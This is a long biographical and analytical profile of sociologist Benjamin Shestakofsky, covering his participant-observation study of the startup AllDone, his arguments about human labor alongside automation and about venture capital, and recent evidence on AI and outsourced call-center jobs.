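# Benjamin Shestakofsky: career, fieldwork and publications

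## Who is Benjamin Shestakofsky, and how did he come to work inside a startup?

Benjamin Shestakofsky is an American sociologist who studies work, technology, organizations and the people who finance them. He has been an assistant professor of information science at Cornell University since autumn 2025. Most of his published work draws on the 19 months he spent as both an employee and a researcher at a San Francisco startup, from February 2012 to August 2013. He calls the company AllDone, a pseudonym, and has also changed the names of the people in it. He used the fieldwork for his doctoral dissertation, several journal articles and a book, *Behind the Startup* (2024), about how investors' money affects a young firm and the people who work for it.

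A startup is a young company built to grow fast, usually before it makes a profit. AllDone ran a platform, a digital system that connects groups of users and sets the terms of their dealings. It connected people who needed a plumber, a wedding photographer or a math tutor with people who did such work for a living. The company raised its money from venture capital funds, which buy a share of a young firm hoping to sell it later for much more.

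### Career

Shestakofsky earned a BA in sociology and American studies at Wesleyan University in 2005 and won a thesis prize in each subject. He then joined a college friend's startup in New York, where he worked for three years as a managing editor. The company ran an online college guide written by students, according to Penn Today's *‘Behind the Startup’ looks at venture capital and inequality*. He described its launch to Larry Au (2024) in *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, for an American Sociological Association newsletter. The founder was 25 and, in Shestakofsky's view, had no idea how to run a company, but he had persuaded a wealthy investor to back him with hundreds of thousands of dollars. He later persuaded a reporter to write a feature for the *New York Times Magazine*. The article came out just as the website went live, and the site crashed. Shestakofsky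 dates his interest in startups to that episode, which showed him how much the way such firms look differs from the way they run.

He entered graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 and received his MA there in 2014 and his PhD in 2018. The University of Pennsylvania hired him as a lecturer that year and made him an assistant professor of sociology in 2019. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) also lists him as core faculty at Penn's Center on Digital Culture and Society from 2019 and as a research affiliate of AI at Wharton, an initiative at the university's business school, from 2023. He taught introductory sociology, an undergraduate seminar on the future of work and a graduate course in field methods.

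In 2024 he received an Early Career Research Award from the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research. The award supports policy-related work on employment by researchers within six years of the PhD (Upjohn Institute, *2024 Dissertation Award*, 2024), so 2024 was about the last year he was eligible. The Upjohn Institute (2024) expects each recipient to write up the funded research and submit it to the institute's working paper series.

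Shestakofsky left a sociology department when he moved to Cornell, though he still introduces himself as a sociologist. Cornell Bowers (2025), the university's college of computing and information science, welcomed him and four other new faculty members in September 2025. By November, Shestakofsky (2025) was advertising online for doctoral students interested in work, technology, organizations and political economy. *Webinar*, a notice from the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) for an online talk scheduled for June 25, 2026, still lists him as an assistant professor.

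### Training at Berkeley

Five sociologists sat on Shestakofsky's dissertation committee, which Michael Burawoy chaired. In the acknowledgments of the dissertation, *Working Algorithms* (2018), he writes that he drafted his first proposal to study startup workers in his second semester, in Kim Voss's course on the sociology of work. He credits Calvin Morrill with teaching him qualitative field methods, Neil Fligstein with repeatedly suggesting other theories that might fit the same data, and Leslie Salzinger with getting him to think about feeling as a part of economic life, which became a large theme of the dissertation.

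The strongest influence on Shestakofsky was Burawoy, who had made his name by working as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant and asking why the workers there worked as hard as they did. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he argued that they had turned the piece-rate system into a game. They were absorbed by the uncertainty of whether they would make their quota on a given shift, and by playing for it they went along with management's rules. His method was participant observation, in which a researcher takes part in the life of a group while recording and analyzing it.

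Burawoy described his own version, the extended case method, in a 1998 article. The researcher takes part in the setting rather than only observing it, and stays long enough to see it change. The researcher must also trace what happens there to outside forces, such as markets or states. The researcher starts with a theory and looks for what it cannot explain, in order to rebuild the theory. Researchers who use this method do not claim that one factory represents all factories.

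All of this is visible in the dissertation, which starts from a dispute over automation between scholars who expect software to wipe out jobs on a new scale and scholars who expect new jobs to grow up around it, as they did around earlier machines. Shestakofsky uses AllDone to show what both camps leave out, the organization in which people build the software and put it to use, though he says he is not generalizing statistically from the company to startups. He also traces changes in people's daily tasks to what investors wanted from the firm at the time. Engineers in San Francisco constantly tested new features to see which would raise the company's numbers, and when he described this to Au, he compared it to the games in Burawoy's work.

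After the fieldwork he taught two semesters of social theory under Burawoy, in 2013 and 2014, and joined the dissertation-writing group that Burawoy held every other week. In 2016 he and three co-authors published an article on teaching social theory through ethnography. Burawoy died in 2025. Shestakofsky came to see AllDone from middle management, unlike Burawoy, who did his factory fieldwork on the shop floor.

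### Getting in

Early in 2012, in his second year at Berkeley, Shestakofsky needed somewhere to observe for a class in participant observation. A friend from graduate school had gone to high school with one of AllDone's founders, whom Shestakofsky calls Martin, and introduced them by e-mail. Shestakofsky offered to work one day a week without pay in exchange for research access. He meant to study office culture and what made young employees commit to a company, and he expected to write a master's paper from the research.

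Shestakofsky behaved like a job candidate rather than a naive student, the role fieldworkers often adopt because people like explaining things to students. He had learned in New York how much the industry runs on confidence, so he asked Martin who AllDone's main competitors were and drew comparisons with his old employer. This worked so well that, after he had spent five days in the office, Martin asked him to double his hours, which made him a paid part-time contractor. Within a few months, he and the executives had agreed on a full-time job for a year, and he withdrew from graduate school to take it.

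In the methodological appendix to his dissertation, Shestakofsky says AllDone let him observe and take notes partly because he was willing to do boring work. His first task was to write the questions that buyers answer when they request a service, such as the size of the house for a cleaning job. About 60 percent of AllDone's service categories had no such questions. Adding them might have brought in an estimated $10,000 a month, but the managers who had started the job had dropped it less than halfway through, so an intern willing to finish it was useful. The founders also thought they had little to hide, and they talked openly about their overseas staff, of whom they were proud.

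He also fit in at the office. At 28, he was the average age there, and he was a white man who had graduated from a selective college and had no family duties to keep him from working in the evening. Executives liked to show off their employees' credentials to board members and potential investors. They soon began presenting Shestakofsky as someone who had dropped out of a Berkeley PhD to join AllDone, although he had told them he intended to go back.

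His full-time titles were director of customer support and operations manager, and he reported to the company's president. About 20 people worked in the San Francisco office. Another 200 or so worked from their homes in the Philippines, mostly processing data, and ten more made and answered phone calls from their homes around Las Vegas. Shestakofsky oversaw customer support in both places and relayed information between them and headquarters. He attended three meetings a week with the San Francisco leadership, held several calls a week with the leaders of the remote teams, and traveled to the Philippines three times and to Las Vegas nine times. He writes that this was arguably the best position in the firm for understanding all three groups at once.

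### The notes and the comparison

Shestakofsky took notes as things happened, usually on his work computer, sometimes on a phone or in a small notebook. On the subway home he began turning the day's jottings into full fieldnotes, then read them over and wrote a commentary on them. This took an hour or two each night, often longer. In the dissertation, he puts words he wrote down on the spot in double quotation marks and words he reconstructed soon afterward in single ones. He also went through thousands of company documents and e-mails, and kept talking informally with former colleagues after he left.

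He used this material to compare AllDone over time and across its three teams. He divided his stay into three phases of about six months each, with a new phase starting when outside events or a change of strategy forced AllDone to rearrange its people and its software. In San Francisco, everyone had been to a selective or elite college, nearly everyone was in their twenties, and all but two were men. The team in the Philippines consisted mostly of college graduates between 20 and 40, more than two-thirds of them women. In Las Vegas, nearly all the workers were women, most of them middle-aged and without a degree. Nearly everyone on the two remote teams was an independent contractor, though most worked full time and with no end date.

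Comparing teams within a single firm is useful because they all face the same investors and the same shifts of strategy, so these can't explain why some teams fare better than others. But these three teams differed in almost every respect, including country, sex, age, task, and pay relative to the local going rate. The comparison can therefore show that the same change felt exciting in one place and miserable in another, but it can't isolate with much precision which differences were responsible.

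### A researcher who was also the boss

Shestakofsky went to AllDone wanting to "study up," the ethnographer's term for research on people with power. This appealed to him partly because he would not have to speak for people less privileged than himself. Within months he was, in his own phrase, the San Francisco team's "outsourcer-in-chief." He assigned one-off projects to the remote teams, wrote the instructions, and explained new features in a weekly e-mail. His study examines how a company fits people and software together, and he did some of that work himself.

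Methodologists call this problem reactivity, meaning that the researcher changes, or even creates, the behavior under study. In the appendix, Shestakofsky follows Burawoy in arguing that an outsider who tries to leave no trace learns little, and that the way people respond to a participant is itself evidence about the place. But he also says he tried to keep his influence small. He had taken over his duties from two of the founders and had no experience with customer support or managing remote teams, so he mostly continued their policies and carried out other people's plans. He tried to hear his subordinates' views of a situation before giving his own. He is convinced that all of this was good middle management as well as good research.

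These two defenses are in some tension, since one welcomes the researcher's influence and the other plays it down. How well they work depends on the claim. As a new middle manager, Shestakofsky did not decide when AllDone would shift its focus from gaining users to earning revenue, so his claims about strategy and investors seem fairly safe from his own influence. His claims about life on the remote teams are more vulnerable to it. He admits that he could rarely observe what workers in the Philippines and Las Vegas said to each other when no manager was listening, and that his account of their cultures therefore describes what they performed in front of one. Some former colleagues spoke more freely after he left, but the warmth and gratitude he reports among the Philippine workers are what they showed him as the manager who assigned their work.

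He learned things by doing the job that he would not have learned by watching. He answered customer complaints that nobody else could settle, which gave him some idea of what the phone agents in Las Vegas put up with in real time. He also held a small grant of stock options, and he admitted to Au that he sometimes caught himself daydreaming with his colleagues about getting rich. That helped him take their hopes seriously. The options also gave him, at least on paper, a financial interest in the company he was writing about.

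Consent is harder to judge. His colleagues knew that he was a researcher, and some occasionally mentioned it, but he generally avoided reminding them because he feared losing access and worried that his bosses would think the research a distraction. He often used "interviewing by comment," in which the researcher makes a remark and lets the other person explain, so that the conversation doesn't sound like an interview. People who dealt with him every day as a manager could easily have forgotten that he was also studying them.

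The case he discusses at greatest length is that of a phone agent he calls Tanya, who had fallen out with Carol, the head of the Las Vegas team. Tanya wrote to ask if she could speak to him in confidence so that he would hear both sides. As a researcher, he badly wanted to talk to her. But he thought his own boss would see it as meddling and that it would undercut Carol's authority, so he declined and showed Carol the message. Carol later fired Tanya, and he knew that as a contractor she would get no unemployment benefits. In the appendix he asks whether he should have stepped outside his role to help her, and leaves the question open. His rule in the field was to do nothing for the sake of the research that an ordinary manager would not have done. In this case the rule kept his research from interfering with the company but did not help Tanya.

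He used his position on the workers' behalf, with mixed results. He got the remote teams advance notice of product changes, so they would no longer learn about them from angry customers. He argued for higher pay in Las Vegas and for sparing the agents one especially unpleasant round of calls, but was unsuccessful both times. He noticed himself playing down the privilege in the founders' story in documents for new hires and making light of the San Francisco office's perks. This eased his embarrassment and, he suspected, helped hide the inequality.

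Shestakofsky later developed the appendix into a paper, "Managing in the Field: Doing Ethnography as a Boss," which he presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2023. In it, he considers whether a researcher can ethically hold power over the people under study and still gain useful insights. In September 2024 his curriculum vitae listed the paper as under revision for the journal *Qualitative Sociology*, which does not appear to have published it since.

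## What did he find about people and software at AllDone?

AllDone still needed more people even as its engineers automated one task after another. Shestakofsky explained why in "Working Algorithms," an article published in *Work and Occupations* in November 2017, and at greater length in his dissertation of the same name. The article won the American Sociological Association's W. Richard Scott Award for Distinguished Scholarship in 2019, according to Omnia, the magazine of Penn's School of Arts and Sciences.

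### The debate over automation

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford were among those who expected software to wipe out jobs. In a widely cited figure, they estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerization within 10 to 20 years. Older programs could only follow rules that a programmer had spelled out, which protected jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, or things people can do but can't explain. Most people can recognize a chair, for instance, but would struggle to write a rule that covers every chair, since some have four legs and some have none. With machine learning, the programmer doesn't need the rule, because the software works out a pattern from thousands of pictures that people have labeled "chair" or "not chair."

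Shestakofsky considers the case made by David Autor, an economist at MIT, the most convincing argument against mass unemployment. Autor pointed out that machine learning still produced odd mistakes, and that software was expensive to build and coped badly with new conditions. He also argued that people notice the jobs a machine takes much sooner than the jobs it creates. In the nineteenth century, for example, power looms took over an estimated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it.

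Shestakofsky agrees with Autor that people will go on working alongside machines. He objects that both camps relied on labor-market statistics, job categories and history, which can't show why one firm automates a task and another leaves it to people. Earlier research suggested that the firm matters a great deal. In the 1980s, Stephen Barley watched two hospital radiology departments start using CT scanners. The same machine changed people's roles differently in each, depending on who had the technical expertise. Shestakofsky told Omnia that researchers increasingly see the value of going to "the so-called shop floor" to watch what happens when new technologies emerge.

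### Machine lag

Roughly half of AllDone's San Francisco staff were engineers and designers, and they relied on the 200 contractors in the Philippines and the ten around Las Vegas. Shestakofsky explains this arrangement with what he calls lags, which are gaps between what managers want and what the software, the users or the organization can do so far. AllDone's managers kept filling these gaps with people.

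Shestakofsky uses the term "machine lag" for the gap AllDone faced in the first half of 2012, when its software fell short of what the company needed. The company had just raised money, and its executives wanted to add users as fast as possible. But it had only four engineers, and recruiting more reportedly took up at least half of their working time. The executives turned to workers in the Philippines for what Shestakofsky calls computational labor, routine information processing that people do to support software or substitute for it. Staff in San Francisco wrote instructions, sometimes with decision trees, that left as little as possible to the workers' judgment. Managers in the Philippines checked the instructions for unclear points before passing them on.

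The clearest case is how AllDone matched buyers with sellers. Someone who wanted a lawn mowed picked the service from a list and submitted the size of the lawn and the date. AllDone promised quotes within 24 hours. A worker in the Philippines then opened the request in a web portal and deleted it if it looked fake, for example if the buyer's name was Mickey Mouse. The portal listed local sellers in related lines of work, and the worker chose those who seemed suitable. Software sent each of them an email or text message, and those who wanted the job paid AllDone a fee to send the buyer a quote. Buyers and sellers had no way of knowing that a person had matched them. As requests increased, managers expanded the matching team from 30 to 68 people.

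This cost very little. People on the Philippine team worked an average of 31 hours a week for an average of $2.50 an hour. If the matchers were typical, 68 of them would have cost about $5,300 a week. This is only an illustration, because the team-wide averages include the managers' pay. Ordinary team members averaged closer to $2 an hour, which would lower the total to about $4,200.

The engineers could have written software to do the matching, but they left it to people because writing, testing and refining the software would have taken time away from projects they thought more valuable. Shestakofsky uses the term reverse substitution for this use of people in place of software. The engineers were open about it. Over dinner, the director of engineering, whom Shestakofsky calls Adam, said the company could already automate its background checks with a simple script, but that it wasn't worth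 the trouble because the Philippine team was so cheap.

Reverse substitution also let engineers test an idea before building it. One engineer wondered whether buyers would be more likely to contact a seller if they could see the seller's profile on Yelp, a review site. He had workers in the Philippines look up 9,000 sellers by hand, found no significant effect, and dropped the idea without learning to use Yelp's programming tools.

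AllDone gave people other tasks because software of the time did them badly. In one project, two dozen workers searched the web for the names and contact details of anyone in the United States who might publish a story about local business. Every website laid out this information differently, so it would have been hard to extract with a program, but a person could find it fairly easily. The team collected some 50,000 contacts and spent more than 11,000 hours on the project over three and a half months, including follow-up messages. It won about 50 times as many stories as a public relations firm that AllDone had hired for the same purpose.

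A third kind of computational labor had to be done by hand to get past search engines' filters. Web pages rank higher in search results if they contain the phrases people search for, such as "affordable tutor." Engineers could have generated such text automatically, but search engines penalized sites where they detected it. So writers in the Philippines wrote about 50,000 short descriptions of sellers' services every month, and the natural variation in their writing got the descriptions past the filters. This is a less reassuring example of people and software working together than the ones Autor had in mind, since the work existed only as long as the filters could distinguish human writing from generated text.

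Shestakofsky compared AllDone to Victorian industry in "More Machinery, Less Labor?", a post he revised in January 2016 for the blog of CASTAC, an anthropologists' committee on science, technology and computing. He drew on the historian Raphael Samuel, who had shown in 1977 how much hand labor steam power created. Steam-driven pumps and fans let miners reach deeper coal, and deeper mines needed more people to haul the coal, prop up the roofs and lay rails. Victorian manufacturers often preferred workers to machines because workers were cheaper and more adaptable, and AllDone's managers said something similar about their workers in the Philippines. But Shestakofsky noted that British factories created their low-wage workforce by breaking up skilled crafts, which the craft workers found degrading, while AllDone found its low-wage workers abroad. Many of AllDone's workers told him that they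 preferred the job to working in a call center.

### Human lag

In the second half of 2012, AllDone's executives turned from attracting users to earning money from them. Users then became the difficulty, because many sellers found the website confusing or suspected the company of cheating them. Shestakofsky calls this problem human lag. The phone agents around Las Vegas dealt with it through emotional labor, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's own feelings at work to affect someone else's. The agents tried to get sellers to trust the software and adapt to it.

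The agents sometimes built trust from scratch. Carol, who led the team, spent 15 minutes on the phone with a furniture refinisher who had an account but did not seem to know what AllDone was. She explained what a request was, looked his up and offered to take him through the rest later.

The agents found it harder to repair sellers' trust. Sellers who had paid to send quotes often heard nothing back, and some accused AllDone of inventing requests to collect the fees. They pointed out that if five wedding photographers answered a worthless request, the company made $75 and the photographers had no chance of getting anything. The agents listened, sometimes gave refunds, and coached sellers on writing better quotes. They also used what they called "tough love." One agent, Nancy, asked an angry contractor whether he got every job he bid on outside AllDone, and he admitted he did not. Shestakofsky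 observes that such calls encouraged sellers to accept the blame for poor results. Some surely did need to write better quotes, but the coaching also protected the company from complaints that were partly fair.

The agents' largest job came when executives decided to end a subscription that let sellers send unlimited quotes for a flat monthly fee. Sellers would instead buy "coins" and spend some on every quote, which would raise some sellers' costs as much as tenfold. The company first tried announcing this by e-mail to 11 sellers, and five wrote back to object. Adam suggested calling people instead. Over the next few months the agents reported what sellers disliked, and the product team responded by lowering the price of a coin and cutting the number of sellers who could compete for each request from ten to five. Then the agents called nearly 5,000 of the most valuable subscribers. Sellers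 insulted them all day for weeks, and every agent cried at some point.

Revenue rose, and the executives said they could not have made the change without the Las Vegas team. They may well have been right, but the evidence doesn't prove it, because AllDone never ran a controlled comparison between phone calls and e-mails. Even with the calls, half of the sellers who had been sending five or more quotes a month stopped sending any.

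### Organizational lag

By the spring of 2013, AllDone had new investors, who expected it to run more like an established business. Shestakofsky uses the term "organizational lag" for the gap between that expectation and the improvised firm he knew. Executives tried to close the gap by hiring experienced managers. Jennifer, a former management consultant with an MBA, took over Shestakofsky's own job. In the Philippines, a new general manager set the hours when team leaders had to be online and worked with Jennifer to revise the performance measures. A long-serving assistant manager there told Shestakofsky that she could not have got her own job under the new standards.

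This lag is less directly relevant to the debate about automation, because the new managers were there more to organize other people than to make up for the software's shortcomings. It does show that growth itself can create much of a firm's demand for labor.

### More automation and more people

The engineers eventually automated matching by training machine-learning software on the matchers' past decisions, and the software took over more and more of the work. Vetting and matching had occupied nearly half of the 200 people in the Philippines, so executives prepared for large layoffs and asked other startups whether they could use the team. But the layoffs didn't happen. Requests kept increasing while the engineers refined the software, and by the time it was ready, the company had found other tasks for most of the people it displaced.

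Some of these tasks came directly from the coin system. Sellers who had to pay for each quote wanted to ask the buyer questions first, so engineers let them do so for free. Some sellers then used the questions to give buyers their phone numbers and avoid the fee. When the engineers wrote a filter to remove phone numbers, the sellers began spelling them out in words. AllDone eventually had people in the Philippines read every question and answer, day and night, before passing it on.

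Shestakofsky concludes that as firms change, they keep creating new work around software, even while they automate particular tasks. AllDone's managers changed their plans in response to investors, competitors or users, and each change produced work that nobody had automated yet. He therefore expects firms to keep needing human labor because they keep changing.

The later headcounts support him up to a point. Within about three years of his departure, AllDone went from eight engineers to 100. The Philippine team grew from 200 people to 800, then shrank to about 450, and by 2017 a phone team of about 250 near Salt Lake City had replaced the ten agents in Las Vegas. But at the peak, 600 of the 800 people in the Philippines were writing text for search engines, and most of the later drop came when managers halved that group because the text seemed to be losing its effect. The company still needed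 people, but the number of workers in the Philippines for each engineer fell from 25 to between four and five.

### How well has the argument held up?

AllDone was one startup, and Shestakofsky observed it from the inside only in 2012 and 2013. Royer (2020), in *Research summary*, warned against extrapolating from a single case and said Shestakofsky had not considered larger, more established companies. Shestakofsky does discuss them briefly in his dissertation. Large firms in stable markets change strategy less often, so he expects them to rearrange people and software more slowly, and he accepts that they may automate more as a result. This is a considerable concession, since many people work for such firms.

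Apart from his findings at AllDone, he predicted in the post for CASTAC that AI would probably fall short of human cognition "for the foreseeable future." In a policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes academic research for policymakers, he wrote that computers that reason exactly as humans do were probably decades away, if not longer.

AI has advanced much faster than he expected. He gave vetting content and collecting data from sources in different formats as examples of tasks that would stay expensive to program, and language models now do both routinely. AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These advances weaken the original reasons for all three kinds of computational labor at AllDone. Models can do much of the work that used to need tacit knowledge, write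 passable descriptions of plumbers, and make it cheaper to build the matching software that AllDone's engineers kept putting off.

His account of why firms keep producing new tasks could still be right despite all of this. But he relied on the forecast more than he acknowledged when considering whether people will do those tasks. If an AI system can take up a new task as soon as a manager thinks of it, a company can change its plans every six months without hiring anyone. People would then get the work only if they were cheaper, more reliable or more welcome to customers than the AI system.

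Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call center workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight quarter-end counts were each lower than a year earlier, which was true of none of the other 62 counts since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone can't prove that chatbots caused it.

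The Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to J.C. Punongbayan's Straits Times column, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is causing the growth by making each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them, as people bought more cloth after the power loom. Rogelberg (2026) reports his argument in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, along with his figure of 2 million call center workers. That figure seems to count the whole outsourcing industry, including software and back-office work, so it's weak evidence about call centers.

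Both trends could be real if companies are cutting support jobs in expensive countries while still sending work to cheaper ones. That would fit Shestakofsky's account of AllDone, where low wages strongly influenced what the engineers automated. But neither set of figures tests his claim directly, because they count jobs across an industry and his claim is about what happens inside firms that keep changing. The industry's count may also miss people like AllDone's contractors, who worked for a foreign company with no legal presence in their country.

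Shestakofsky still expects companies to want people on the phone, though his reasons have shifted somewhat. He told Rogelberg in May 2026 that he doesn't think language models can yet handle customers' more complex problems. Even if they become able to, he expects some companies to keep offering human contact because it makes customers feel noticed. That is a reasonable prediction about firms that compete on service, but demand for human contact would do little for people whose work customers never see.

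CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to take over tasks that outsourced workers used to do. The Straits Times reports that entry-level jobs are the problem, even as the Philippine industry grows. The matching, checking and copywriting that people in the Philippines did for AllDone was largely this kind of work.

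## What does "Behind the Startup" say about venture capital?

In *Behind the Startup* (2024), Shestakofsky argues that the harm startups do comes less from bad founders or badly designed algorithms than from the way investors finance them. Venture capital funds need the companies they own to become much more valuable quickly. At AllDone, he found that people kept considering what the next investor would want when they made decisions. He did not find toxic leaders or out-of-control software. He concludes that people who want fairer technology should worry more about who pays for it than about how it is designed.

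Shestakofsky's 2017 article, "Working Algorithms," examined what work software creates. His dissertation, which has the same title, already described how the pursuit of venture capital guided AllDone's strategy, but it discussed investors mostly to explain why the company's goals kept changing. Investors are the subject of the book, and "Working Algorithms" is the title of one of its seven chapters, according to UC Press' *Behind the Startup* page. He told Penn Today that after several papers on algorithmic systems he wanted to "step back even further" and look at the money that had set it all in motion. He had used the same image in "Stepping Back to Move Forward," a 2020 essay in *Communication and the Public* whose subtitle calls for "centering capital" in discussions of technology and the future of work.

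The new emphasis leads to different remedies. Better software might have solved the problem if AllDone needed cheap contractors only because its software fell short. But if investors wanted constant experiments, better software would only have freed the engineers to start another experiment.

### How the money works

A venture capital fund pools money from outside investors such as pension funds, adds a little of its own, and spreads it over a number of startups. It collects its returns when a larger company buys one of them or one lists on the stock market. Shestakofsky told Au that funds expect nine out of ten of their startups to fail or to gain too little value to matter. The tenth has to make up for the others. Sequoia Capital first put $585,000 into Airbnb, and after Airbnb went public that stake was worth over $4 billion, nearly 7,000 times as much.

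If a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies and nine return nothing, the tenth has to return $30 million to triple the fund's money. A company that doubles in value and then earns a steady profit for decades is a good business, but it does very little for this fund. Fund managers also have a legal duty to put their own investors' financial interests first, which limits what even a sympathetic manager can do for a startup's workers or users.

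Startups raise venture capital in rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, investors buy shares at a price that implies a value for the whole company. A startup that is losing money needs the next round to survive, so its founders have to produce whatever the next investors look for before the cash runs out.

Shestakofsky's term "valuation lag" describes the gap between when investors buy in and when the company is worth what they are counting on. Nathan Schneider (2025) explains in a review for *Information & Culture* that the book pairs it with "technical drag" and "trust drag," the ways software and users' doubts hold the company back from what it has promised. These two closely resemble machine lag and human lag in the earlier work, but Shestakofsky now ties them to the company's value on paper. AllDone's staff sometimes hid the gap from investors. When investors signed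 up to test the platform, contractors secretly gave them more personal service than ordinary users got and disguised it as the software's normal operation.

AllDone's turn from attracting users to earning revenue followed this schedule. Peter, the chief executive, told the staff that a startup seeking a Series B round typically has to show substantial revenue growth as well as a large audience. Executives introduced the coins for this reason, and the company soon raised another round. The new investors wanted a more orderly business that could one day make a profit, but they did not need it to do so yet. In *Structures of Capital and Sociotechnical Change* (2024), Shestakofsky and Caitlin Petre, a media scholar at Rutgers University, write that even later-stage startups care less about profit than about the price investors will get when they sell.

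### What the engineers didn't build

The article with Petre has some of the most direct evidence for the book's thesis because it shows investors' wishes influencing ordinary product decisions. At one all-office meeting, the product manager, Josh, used a slide to explain that the team would favor projects that sent signals to investors. He said one question would guide their choices: "What will a Series B investor want to see?"

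An engineer named Bill told Adam, AllDone's director of engineering, that he wanted to give sellers more control over their profiles because he thought happier sellers would recommend AllDone to other people. Adam said no, and AllDone didn't pursue the idea. The company was still losing a lot of money, he said, and "we need a storyline that's compelling from an investment perspective." Referrals from sellers wouldn't provide one, since most of AllDone's traffic came from search engines.

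Shestakofsky and Petre treat this as a case of investors' preferences winning out over users' needs. Adam's words support that reading, but he also had an ordinary commercial reason, since referrals brought in few people. A thrifty owner with no investors might have turned Bill down too. The episode is stronger evidence of how people at AllDone justified their choices than of what sellers would have got from a company with different owners.

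Petre had spent six months, starting in 2013, at Chartbeat, a startup that sold newsrooms live figures on how many people were reading their articles. It was further along than AllDone, having closed its Series B round more than a year before she arrived. Some clients wanted advice on what to do with the figures. An employee told Petre this was difficult to offer because consulting firms bill by the hour, so there is "no multiplier on your value," and they don't raise venture capital. Software can be sold to a thousand more customers without a thousand more hours of work, which makes it attractive to a fund. Clients had to interpret the figures mostly by themselves, and Petre found that this often led to confusion, power struggles and low morale in newsrooms.

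Chartbeat did spend time and money making its product habit-forming, because it needed to keep subscribers. Its designers built a speedometer-like dial that appeared to break when a site had exceptionally many visitors, so that journalists would celebrate. The two startups built different things at different stages, but both aimed to raise the company's value.

### Assetization

Scholars call turning something into an investment "assetization." *Assetization*, a collection edited by Kean Birch and Fabian Muniesa, defines an asset as anything that someone can control, trade and turn into a stream of revenue. A house, for example, is an asset to a landlord who buys it for the rent and the resale price. Shestakofsky thinks of venture-backed startups in the same way. In Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital’s Impact on Startups* (2024), he said that they are "first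 and foremost" financial assets, and only then makers of products.

He develops this in *The labor of assetization*, published in *Socio-Economic Review* online in 2024 and in print in January 2025. Other researchers had shown how venture capitalists get the firms they fund to do what they want, but had paid less attention to how startups organize work to raise the firm's value. Shestakofsky uses AllDone's three teams to show how startups do this.

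The engineers in San Francisco enjoyed running experiments, and every improvement in the numbers also made their stock options more likely to pay off. The contractors' data work in the Philippines was monotonous, but Shestakofsky told Au that it wasn't necessarily stressful and that AllDone was no "digital sweatshop." Managers cared most about growth and had little reason to push for more output from people who cost so little. So although the investors' impatience made life hard for other people at AllDone, it seems to have partly protected the Philippine team for a while.

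The agents around Las Vegas fared worst. They earned close to the minimum wage to talk to users who had just discovered that the prices had changed, while engineers saw users as figures in a spreadsheet.

### Who gained and who paid

Contractors on the two remote teams made up 92 percent of AllDone's workforce. They received no health insurance or retirement contributions from the company, and almost none owned any part of it, while everyone in the San Francisco office had some equity. The managers there often said that AllDone could never have grown as it did without the remote teams. Shestakofsky considers the gap in equity more important than the gap in wages, because he thinks people increasingly get rich from what they own rather than from what they earn.

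In an interview for the University of California Press blog, Shestakofsky cited figures showing that 78 percent of partners in venture capital firms are white and 16 percent are women. Of the founders these firms fund, 91 percent are men.

Sellers were hurt too, since many relied on AllDone for part of their living and had to adjust each time it changed its business model. Shestakofsky opened a 2024 essay for a general audience with one of them, Will, a web designer in Los Angeles who had started giving guitar lessons through the platform. The essay appeared as *Are Venture Capitalists Silicon Valley’s Biggest Villains?* in Zócalo Public Square, an online magazine, and in a shorter version in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. His answer, given in the subtitle, is that venture capitalists win praise for funding innovation but actually fund exponential growth that makes them rich.

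AllDone closed the Las Vegas operation in August 2014, a year after Shestakofsky left, and the call center near Salt Lake City took over its work. The company later became a "unicorn," a private startup worth more than $1 billion, and eventually reached a valuation above $3 billion.

Workers in the Philippines had built what Shestakofsky describes as a culture of "familial love," which AllDone's managers encouraged and tried to spread to Las Vegas. As the company grew richer and more formal, many of the Filipino workers came to feel that it had betrayed its obligations to the family.

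Venture capital explains the speed of these changes, and the size of the fortune that the contractors had no share in, more convincingly than it explains the changes themselves. Plenty of companies without venture investors hire cheap labor abroad, and any firm that grew so fast might have replaced ten people working from home with a proper call center. Shestakofsky and Petre note that large public companies also outsource and cut staff to please shareholders.

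### His proposals

The book's conclusion, "Reorganizing Innovation," starts with companies that do without venture capital. Craigslist, the online bulletin board, is privately owned and has taken little outside money. It charges for a few kinds of listings, such as job postings in certain cities, has barely changed its design since 1995, and doesn't sell its users' data. Amara is a nonprofit that provides translation and captioning. It pays experienced US workers up to $15 an hour and, unlike Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lets them talk to each other. Up & Go is a New York house-cleaning platform owned by its cleaners, who keep 95 percent of what customers pay and earn an average of $22.25 an hour, about $5 above the local norm.

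Founders would have to choose these forms of ownership, and Shestakofsky doesn't expect many to do so unprompted. He points out that Craigslist became popular before today's giant companies were around to buy or copy their rivals. Cooperatives struggle to raise initial funding and then to win customers from large competitors. He therefore also proposes changes that people other than founders would have to make.

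| Who would act | What they would do | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and state agencies that give startups grants or loans | Require recipients to cap prices or share profits | Taxpayers would get a return on money that now helps founders build private fortunes |
| City governments | Take shares in startups that they support through "incubators" | Part of the profits would go to the city |
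| Labor unions | Run their own venture funds, as unions in Quebec do, and check working conditions before investing | Startups would need decent conditions to get the money, and gains would support workers' pensions |
| Congress, on taxes | Tax fund managers' cut of the profits as income, raise capital gains rates, and end an exemption for early startup stock | Venture investing would lose some of its tax advantage |
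| Pension lawmakers and regulators | Restore limits on risky investments, which the government loosened in the late 1970s | Venture funds would have less money to invest |
| Labor lawmakers and regulators | Stop firms from misclassifying employees as contractors, or give contractors more benefits, and make firms monitor their suppliers of labor abroad | Remote workers would get more protection |
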